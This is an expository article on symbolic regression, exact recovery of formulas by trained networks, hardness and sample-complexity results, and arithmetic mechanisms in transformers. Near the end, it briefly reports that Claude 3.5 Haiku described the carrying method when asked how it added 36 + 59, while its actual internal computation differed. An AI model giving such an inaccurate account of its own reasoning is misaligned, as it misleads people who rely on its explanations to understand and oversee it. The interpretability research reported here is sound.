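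The search for a formula can also start from an ordinary network. In 2020, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained networks on the motion of interacting particles. One part of each network computed a "message" for every pair of particles, and another part used the sum of the messages to predict a particle's acceleration. A penalty kept the messages as simple as possible, so they came to represent the forces between the particles, up to a linear change of coordinates. Symbolic regression then only had to find a formula for the message, which depends on a few properties of two particles, rather than for the whole system.

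This division makes problems with many variables manageable, so Cranmer recommends the approach for high-dimensional data. But the formula describes the network, which only approximates the data. If the network has learned a slightly wrong force, the best formula for its messages may also be slightly wrong.

### Models that write formulas

A transformer can learn to write formulas one symbol at a time, as language models write text. It trains on random formulas, each paired with a table of its values. Given a new table, it writes a sequence of symbols, such as "×, a, √, a" for a·√a. An optimizer can then improve the constants. A well-known model of this kind is the end-to-end transformer (E2E), which Kamienny and colleagues published in 2022. Deep Symbolic Regression (DSR) also uses a network to write formulas but trains it from scratch on each data set, using rewards to make formulas with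 small errors more likely.

Pre-training takes a lot of computation, but each new problem is then quick to solve. Pre-trained models do worse on data unlike their training examples. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three of them 100 values of x². The models recovered the formula much less often when the range of x moved away from the one used in their training, even though the function was the same.

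Large language models can guide the search with subject knowledge from their training. In a typical design, the model takes a description of the variables and generates formulas with blanks for the constants. A separate program fits the constants and measures the errors. The best formulas then go into the next prompt as examples to improve on.

A model's prior knowledge of formulas makes testing difficult. Given the variable names "distance from the Sun" and "orbital period", a model can produce Kepler's law without using the data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore consider formulas from Wikipedia and other public sites unsuitable for testing how well such models generalize. Instead, they generate 1,000 formulas and keep them secret. Users receive only tables of values and submit their formulas for scoring. The order of the problems, rows and variables changes with every request. Another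 benchmark, LLM-SRBench, addresses the same problem by using new and altered equations.

### Accurate is not the same as correct

The usual measure of accuracy is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean).

A perfect fit has R² = 1. Many researchers count a problem as solved accurately if R² is above 0.999 on test data, which means the typical error is below about 3% of the target's standard deviation. The five straight segments that approximate x² between 0 and 1 reach an R² of 0.9994, so they pass this test without containing the formula x².

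The benchmark SRBench, which *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) introduced, therefore measures recovery separately. A formula g is a "symbolic solution" for the true formula f if g doesn't simplify to a constant and

f − g is a constant, or f/g is a nonzero constant.

For the target x², both x² + 5 and 3x² pass, but 3x² + 5 and x² + 0.01x don't. The rule therefore allows one wrong constant, either added to the whole formula or multiplying it, and no others.

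Rounding constants first makes the SRBench rule more lenient. *LegoSR* (2026), a study of searches guided by AI agents, rounds them to three significant digits before applying the rule. For example, fitting c·a^p to Kepler's six planets gives about 0.997·a^1.504. Rounding changes the exponent to 1.50, and the factor 0.997 doesn't matter under the rule, so this fit would count as recovering Kepler's law.

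The rule is hard to check by computer because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that algebra software failed to recognize many correct answers. The paper therefore counts a formula as "recovered" if its R² is above 0.99 on clean data, which measures accuracy rather than equality. Kahlmeyer and colleagues compare formulas at 1,000 random points between −100 and 100, far outside most of the training data. In their tests, this method gave the same recovery rates as algebra software and was much faster.

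The gap between accuracy and recovery can be large. The table shows results on 120 physics equations from *SRCO* (2026), which introduces the method of that name. Operon is another genetic program.

| Method | R² above 0.999 | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Operon | 58.2% | 39.8% |
| SRCO | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| PySR | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| E2E transformer | 15.0% | 2.7% |

Removing terms with coefficients below 0.00001 raises SRCO's recovery rate to 28.3%, which shows how much recovery depends on cleaning up the output. The need for cleanup is greater in *MorphingNet* (2026). Its networks reach R² above 0.999 on 97.0% of SRBench's noise-free problems, but the typical result has 59 operations and 216 constants before a further step that searches for simpler structure.

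### How often programs find the right formula

In the 2021 SRBench study, AI Feynman recovered 53% of the formulas from data without noise, and the next best method recovered 27%. The comparison somewhat favored AI Feynman, because most of the equations came from a collection its developers had made to test it.

PySR recovered 29% of the 1,000 secret formulas of Kahlmeyer and colleagues. An older genetic program, gplearn, recovered 5%, and DSR, Operon and the E2E transformer recovered practically none. All programs ran with their default settings, so careful tuning might improve these results. On known physics equations, PySR found nearly all formulas with one to three operations but almost none with more than 13.

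PySR did much worse in *Func-JEPA* (2026). Given 64 clean samples per function, it fitted the data accurately but recovered only 3% of 100 formulas. The paper's own method, which represents whole functions as vectors, recovered 45% to 47% of a set of 300 formulas from data with 1% noise. PySR's recovery rate ranges from 3% to 36% depending on the test, so scores from different papers are not comparable. A new method also usually does best on the test in the paper that introduces it.

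Noise makes recovery harder, but how much harder varies between tests. SRBench uses noise levels of 0, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. In *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), the recovery rates of PySR and another genetic program, GOMEA, fell to nearly zero as soon as the data contained noise, while those of methods based on reinforcement learning declined gradually. The paper suggests that genetic programs fit the noise because they select for small errors. Kahlmeyer and colleagues, however, found that PySR's recovery rate declined steadily. Noise can also reduce accuracy on clean test data. For MorphingNet, the share of problems with R² above 0.999 stays at 96.3% with 1% noise but drops to 70.1% with 10%.

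Historical data may be the most realistic test. Cranmer collected data for nine laws that scientists first found empirically, using the original measurements where possible, and ran six programs five times on each. PySR found seven of the laws, including Kepler's, in every run, but never found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. DSR found Kepler's law in four of its five runs, and the other four programs never did. EQL and the E2E transformer found none of the nine laws, but 29 of EQL's 45 runs ended without a usable formula, so its score partly reflects problems with the software. Cranmer developed PySR and judged the results by eye, accepting small errors in the constants.

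Aldeia and colleagues got less encouraging results on similar data. Only one of their 25 methods recovered an accepted law, Leavitt's relation between the brightness and period of certain stars. On almost every data set, no method found a formula that improved on the accepted one in length or accuracy without being worse in the other.

### Why the data may not settle the formula

Even a perfect search would face the problem that many formulas fit the same data. If f fits the values at x₁, …, x_n exactly, then so does

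f(x) + k·(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x_n)

for every number k. More data rules out some formulas but always leaves infinitely many. With noise, the true formula usually doesn't even have the smallest error.

A formula that fits the original data better can be less accurate on new data, as happens with Kepler's data. The formula 0.997·a^1.504, which calculates a planet's orbital period in years from its distance a from the Sun in astronomical units, is within about 0.3% for all six planets Kepler knew. The formula a·√a is off by 1.0% for Mercury, mostly because Kepler's value for its distance was slightly too high. But for Uranus and Neptune, which were discovered later, a·√a is accurate to within 0.1%, while 0.997·a^1.504 is off by about 1%.

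The choice of formula therefore has to rest partly on a preference for short ones. This preference is reasonable because there are so few short formulas. Only 72 trees have up to four nodes, so one of them would be very unlikely to match six planets to within 1% if it had nothing to do with the true law. The same operations give roughly 10¹⁴ trees of 20 nodes, so a close fit by one of those is much weaker evidence.

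Counting nodes is a crude measure of length, since 1.504 counts the same as 2. Minimum description length, which Boué recommends for comparing models, also counts the digits of the constants. The seven digits in 0.997·a^1.504 take about 23 bits, but the better fit saves fewer than ten bits in describing the errors for six planets, so a·√a has the shorter total description. With many more planets and fits as good as these, the better fit could save more bits than the extra digits take.

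Preferring shorter formulas can also lead to the wrong one. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the two differ by less than 0.05%, so a program fitting slightly noisy data in this range will probably leave out the logarithm, even if it is scientifically important. At x = 0.1, however, x² is 0.01 and x² + log x is about −2.3 with the natural logarithm, so a few measurements at small x would help more than a better search.

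Theory can also provide evidence for a formula. *AI Descartes* (2021) combines symbolic regression with automated reasoning, which measures how far each candidate formula is from what a background theory implies. For Kepler's law, this added little to the comparison with the data, because the measurements already agreed closely with the theory. Automated reasoning can help more when several formulas fit the data equally well.

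### How hard is the search?

In 2022, Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, as Cranmer notes. If a method could always find the best formula in polynomial time, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

Finding a best-fitting formula can be computationally hard even with a single data point and addition as the only allowed operation. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20. If the target is 44, the formula x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃ fits exactly. If the target is 43, no formula fits exactly, because no combination of sixes, nines and twenties adds up to 43. For arbitrary lists of whole numbers, deciding whether such a sum exists is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. A program that could always find a best-fitting formula would solve this problem too.

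The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, where the numbers in the example can be chosen adversarially. It doesn't show that the laws scientists look for are among the hard cases. NP-hardness by itself also doesn't prove that the search takes exponential time, even if P and NP differ.

An exhaustive search can also find short formulas. Kahlmeyer and colleagues report that their program, which enumerates small expressions, recovered 40 physics formulas every time with only five samples per input variable. PySR recovered 96.5% of them from the same amount of data. In the example with five operations, each additional node multiplies the number of trees by more than six, so enumeration soon becomes impractical. Methods such as AI Feynman postpone this problem by splitting a long formula into short ones, which works only if the formula has parts that can be separated using the data.

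## Does training find the exact solution when the network can represent it?

Training can find an exact solution, but it often misses one that exists. Trees of the eml operator are the clearest example, because experimenters can choose a target that the tree matches exactly for some setting of its weights. Success there depends heavily on the number of levels and the starting weights. Ordinary networks usually learn an approximation that gets worse outside the training data, although some have learned to do whole-number arithmetic without errors.

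### Searching for a known formula

To make the operator eml(x, y) = e^x − ln y trainable, Odrzywołek built complete trees of emls in which every input is an adjustable mixture,

α + βx + γf,

where f is the output of the eml below. (Inputs at the bottom have no γ term.) If one of the three coefficients is 1 and the others are 0, the mixture selects the constant, the variable or the smaller tree. With one variable, a tree with n levels has 5·2ⁿ − 6 coefficients, or 14 for two levels and 314 for six.

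Each run had three stages:

1. Start from random coefficients and reduce the error by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every coefficient a little in the direction that lowers the error.
2. Push the coefficients toward 0 or 1.
3. Set each one to exactly 0 or 1 and read off the formula.

The targets were eml trees, such as ln(e − ln(e^x − ln y)), so an exact solution existed. The table shows the results of more than 1,000 runs. Its last column counts the possible outcomes of the third stage for trees with one variable, although many outcomes give the same formula.

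| Levels | Runs that recovered the target | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 144 |
| 3 | about 25% | 186,624 |
| 4 | about 25% | about 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | below 1% | about 9 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 0 of 448 | about 7 × 10⁴⁸ |

At four levels, gradient descent did far better than random guessing could. At six levels it failed in all 448 runs, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.7%. The successful runs had mean squared errors of about 10^(−32), which is what rounding alone produces.

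Odrzywołek also started some runs near the solution by adding random noise to the correct coefficients. All of them returned to the exact values, even in trees of five and six levels. The right formula is therefore a stable end point, but random starts rarely lead to it. In a later paper, Odrzywołek concludes that optimization, not expressivity, limits such experiments.

In a simpler test, a three-level tree fitted to values of ln x became exactly ln x after rounding. It was therefore also correct outside the range of the data, where an approximation could be wrong.

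### Moving the variables

In *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, Gupta and LaGrow (2026) tested whether success also depends on where the variables can enter the tree. They did more than 12,000 training runs, by Odrzywołek's count. All the trees had three levels. In one architecture, x could enter at every level but y only at the bottom. In another, both variables could enter only at the bottom. A hybrid allowed both variables to enter at the bottom and the top.

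The training data were 441 points with x and y between 1 and 3. A run counted as exact only if its final formula also matched the target at 500 points between 0.5 and 5, to within about a millionth. The rates for two of the targets show how much the architecture can matter:

| Target | x at every level | Both variables only at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| e − e^x + ln y | 0% | 99.6% |
| e^e/(e^y − ln x) | 100% | 16.8% |

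The first architecture can represent every formula that the second can, so expressivity can't explain the 0%. Gupta and LaGrow suspect that the cause is the difference between eml's two inputs. The slope of e^a grows rapidly with a, while the slope of ln b shrinks as b grows. Corrections to the weights therefore tend to get stronger as they pass through left inputs and weaker as they pass through right ones, which can leave one variable with too little influence on training. With arctan(a) − sinh(b), an operator that reverses this imbalance, no architecture recovered more than 2% of any target. Measurements of the corrections during training fit the explanation in the clearest cases but don't prove it.

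The comparison is also confounded because the architectures used different methods for choosing starting weights. In a test with sinh(a) − arctan(b), the bottom-only architecture recovered one target in 84.4% of runs with its own starting weights and in 0 of 64 runs with the other architecture's. Starting weights alone can therefore make nearly as large a difference as the one in the table.

In 3,776 trials covering every combination of architecture and operator, training never recovered a "balanced" target tree, in which both inputs of the top operator are themselves operators applied to the variables. This puts the true recovery rate below about 0.1%. Balanced targets use only two of the three levels, so depth doesn't explain the failures.

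Many runs failed at the last step, when rounding set the coefficients to 0 or 1. Out of 5,376 runs, 77% fitted the data closely while the inputs were still mixtures, but only 32% did after rounding. In the 45% that fitted only before rounding, training had found a good approximation made of blended formulas, and rounding it didn't produce the exact formula.

Trying several architectures helps. For e^x − 1, a rescaled version of the law for current through a diode, two of the architectures succeeded in 18 and 22 of 32 runs. Choosing whichever result had the smaller error on new data raised the number of successes to 28. The bottom-only architecture always failed, this time because it can't represent the formula. In a small test with four levels, its success rate on one type of target also fell from 99.6% to 0.8%.

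### Good fits without a formula

Letting the coefficients take any value makes it easier to fit the data but harder to get a formula. Germany, Abdo and Bakarji (2026), in *EML Trees Are Universal Approximators*, gave each node six free weights, as in

a·e^(bx + c) + d·ln(ey + f),

and replaced the logarithm with a variant that also accepts negative inputs. Within 30 seconds of training, such trees fitted four of five test functions with a relative error below 1%. The four included x³ − x and sin x.

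Germany and colleagues then tried to round the 42 weights of three-level trees to whole numbers from −2 to 2, as long as this didn't increase the loss by more than 30%. At most seven weights could be rounded in any tree, and no node had six whole-number weights. The tree for x³ − x was accurate to about 0.7%, but it added up exponential and logarithmic curves with weights such as 1.516 and −0.654.

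This experiment shows that a network built from the operations of a formula can fit a function well without containing an exact formula for it. It doesn't show that training missed an exact solution. The same paper's construction for x³ − x needs 12 nodes, while the fitted tree had seven, and no real-valued tree of this kind can equal sin x.

Odrzywołek has proposed a design closer to an ordinary network. It uses complex numbers, layers that can divide, and the activation F(z) = e^z + ln z. With suitable choices of the logarithm,

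e^z = [F(3z) − F(z) − ln 3]/[F(2z) − F(z) − ln 2] − 1,

because the logarithms cancel and leave (e^(3z) − e^z)/(e^(2z) − e^z) = e^z + 1. The network can then obtain ln z by subtraction, and from these two functions all the others. Odrzywołek leaves open whether such a network would train well.

### A neuron that gets stuck

Training can miss an exact solution even with a single neuron. Take a neuron with the squaring activation and output a(wx)², and train it on many values of x². It equals x² whenever aw² = 1. If the steps are very small, gradient descent changes a and w at rates proportional to

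(1 − aw²)w² and 2(1 − aw²)aw.

From these rates, w² and 2a² always change by the same amount, so w² − 2a² stays constant during training. The outcome depends on this constant if a starts out negative:

- From a = −1 and w = 1, the constant is −1. Then 2a² is always at least 1, so a can't rise above −0.71, although it would have to become positive. Instead, w shrinks to 0 and the network outputs 0 for every x.
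- From a = −1 and w = 2, the constant is 2. Then w² can't fall below 2, so a keeps rising and passes 0. It approaches 0.42 while w approaches 1.54, which gives aw² = 1.

If a starts out positive and w isn't 0, training always approaches x². In a layer with several such neurons, one that starts this way is enough. With ten neurons and random signs, all the output weights start out negative in only one case in 1,024, and even then training may succeed. Extra neurons that the exact solution doesn't need can therefore make it easier to find.

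### How many examples are enough?

An algorithm can also fail because the data don't determine the target. Sutherland (2025), in the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, points out that no fixed number of examples is enough to learn every yes-or-no classification that a universal family of networks can produce. For any m, suppose a learner gets m examples drawn from 2m equally likely points, with each point labeled by a coin toss. Some network in the family matches the labels, whatever they are. But the learner has seen at most m of the points and can only guess the rest, so it is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. The number of examples therefore has to depend on the target, and one way to allow for this is to try small networks before larger ones.

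It doesn't help much to know that a small network can represent the target. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, divide the cube into 10¹⁰ cells of side 1/10. For any one cell, three ReLU neurons per input can compute a tent function that rises from 0 to 1 and back within the cell's range. The network

ReLU(tent(x₁) + … + tent(x₁₀) − 9)

is then 1 at the center of the cell and 0 everywhere outside it. It has 31 neurons. Unless the data include a point in that cell, they can't distinguish this network from the constant 0, and any answer is wrong by at least ½ for one of the two. Choosing the points one at a time doesn't help, because every value so far would be 0.

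Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved a general version in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. They studied the class of all functions of d inputs that ReLU networks approximate at a given rate. However fast that rate is, any algorithm that learns from function values needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) values to guarantee a uniform error of ε for the whole class. Learning these functions from examples therefore suffers from the curse of dimensionality, even though small networks can approximate them.

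Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculated lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn a ReLU network. One bound covers networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of up to six neurons, with no weight or bias larger than 2 in absolute value. Each network has at most 67 weights and biases, but a method that can learn any such network to within 1/1024 needs at least 9,216 examples. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of weights and up to 45 neurons per layer, the bound is about 10¹⁶⁰.

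These bounds are much milder for average error, because a spike in one small cell hardly affects the average. The number of examples needed for a small mean squared error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network on 1,000 values of ln(sin 50x + 2) + sin 5x. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, about 68 times as much.

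Knowing the form of the target can remove the problem. Exact values at m different points determine a one-variable polynomial of degree less than m, so three values are enough to identify x² among polynomials of degree at most two. Berner and colleagues note that one could fit such a polynomial first and then build a network from it, but this is very different from how people normally train networks.

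### Which hardness results survive

Finding the best weights can be hard even with a small, fixed data set. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, proved that minimizing the squared error is NP-hard for a single ReLU neuron. For one hidden layer of two or more neurons, the problem is NP-hard even if some network of that size fits the data perfectly. The limit on size matters because one neuron per data point is always enough for a perfect fit.

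Goel and colleagues also derived lower bounds on the running time, but the proofs of some of these no longer hold. They assume a stronger form of the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that even distinguishing satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those that are far from satisfiable takes exponential time. Any algorithm that solves 3-SAT can make this distinction, so the stronger hypothesis was refuted along with the original in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation, after OpenAI's, with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, so the affected bounds may hold, but they need new proofs.

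Other running-time bounds in the same paper depend on the assumption that it is hard to find the densest part of a network of points and links, even approximately. If this assumption covers networks with only a few links per point, the new algorithms refute it too, because such problems translate into 3-SAT with proportionally many variables. For dense networks, the translation produces too many variables for the algorithms to show whether the assumption holds.

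Neither the NP-hardness results nor the bounds on the number of examples depend on the refuted hypothesis. The bounds would hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Berner and colleagues also cite running-time results that rest on assumptions from cryptography. The new 3-SAT algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time, so they don't contradict the usual forms of those assumptions.

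All these results concern the worst case. Someone training a network on x² has one particular target, and the experiments with eml are better evidence about such cases than a proof of NP-hardness.

### Beyond the training data

Ordinary networks rarely continue a formula correctly outside the range of their data. Along any straight path, a ReLU network's output eventually follows a single straight line, as the output of the one fitted to Kepler's planets did beyond Saturn. The network with five segments that matches x² at 0, 0.2, …, 1 has a slope of 1.8 on its last segment, so it outputs 17.2 at x = 10 instead of 100. With a hundred segments, it outputs 18.91. Adding segments greatly improves the fit between 0 and 1 but barely reduces the error at 10, because the last slope only gets closer to 2.

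Keyulu Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that trained ReLU networks become nearly linear soon after they leave the range of the data, so outside that range they fail on most curved targets but can succeed on linear ones. They also proved that training learns a linear function exactly in one case, where the network has one hidden layer without biases, its width tends to infinity, and its output is zero before training.

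This is because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, so such a network is the sum of a linear part and a combination of absolute values. Between opposite inputs x and −x, the linear part changes sign and the absolute-value part stays the same. If the data include such pairs in d perpendicular directions, where d is the input dimension, fitting them determines the linear part and makes the absolute-value part zero at those points. In the infinite-width limit, training makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the data, which keeps the absolute-value part at zero everywhere.

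The opposite pairs are essential. If a network with one input is trained on f(x) = x using only the points 1, 2 and 3, the neurons with negative weights are never active, so training doesn't change them. The network learns ReLU(x), which is 0 instead of −1 at x = −1.

### Exact addition on a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on about 30% of all input pairs to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. At first it only memorized these examples. After much longer training, it also answered the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

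By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds a and b:

1. It represents each number as an angle, using cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes a score close to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.
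4. It adds up the scores for several values of w and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The most closely analyzed network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. With the frequency 2π/113 alone, the scores would be 1 and 0.998, so a small error could change the network's answer.

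The network computes these cosines and products only approximately, but the errors are too small to change which answer scores highest, so it can give exact answers without containing an exact formula. This works because there are only 113 possible answers, so it doesn't carry over to functions such as x² on the real numbers.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that similar networks sometimes learn a different method, in which the scores also depend on the difference between a and b. Both methods give correct sums, so correct answers alone don't show which one a network uses.

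### How language models add and multiply

Similar mechanisms appear in language models not trained specifically to add. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three medium-sized models on sums of numbers below 100. The models represented each number roughly as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, the circle of period 10 encodes the last digit. To add, the models appeared to combine the angles much as the modular network does.

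Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum at about 92, and another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so its explanation wasn't evidence of the method it used.

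Multiplication is a clearer case of training missing a solution. Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small transformer trained on products of two four-digit numbers got fewer than 1% of them completely right. They then trained the same architecture with written intermediate steps, which they gradually removed until the model gave the answer directly. This model got nearly all products right, so the architecture could represent a solution that ordinary training hadn't found.

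The middle digits of the product were difficult because each depends on many pairs of digits and on carries from the right. The successful model had learned to store products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieve them when needed. Ordinary training had produced weights that lacked these connections. Bai and colleagues then left out the written steps but also trained the model to predict the running sum behind each digit, and accuracy rose to about 99%.
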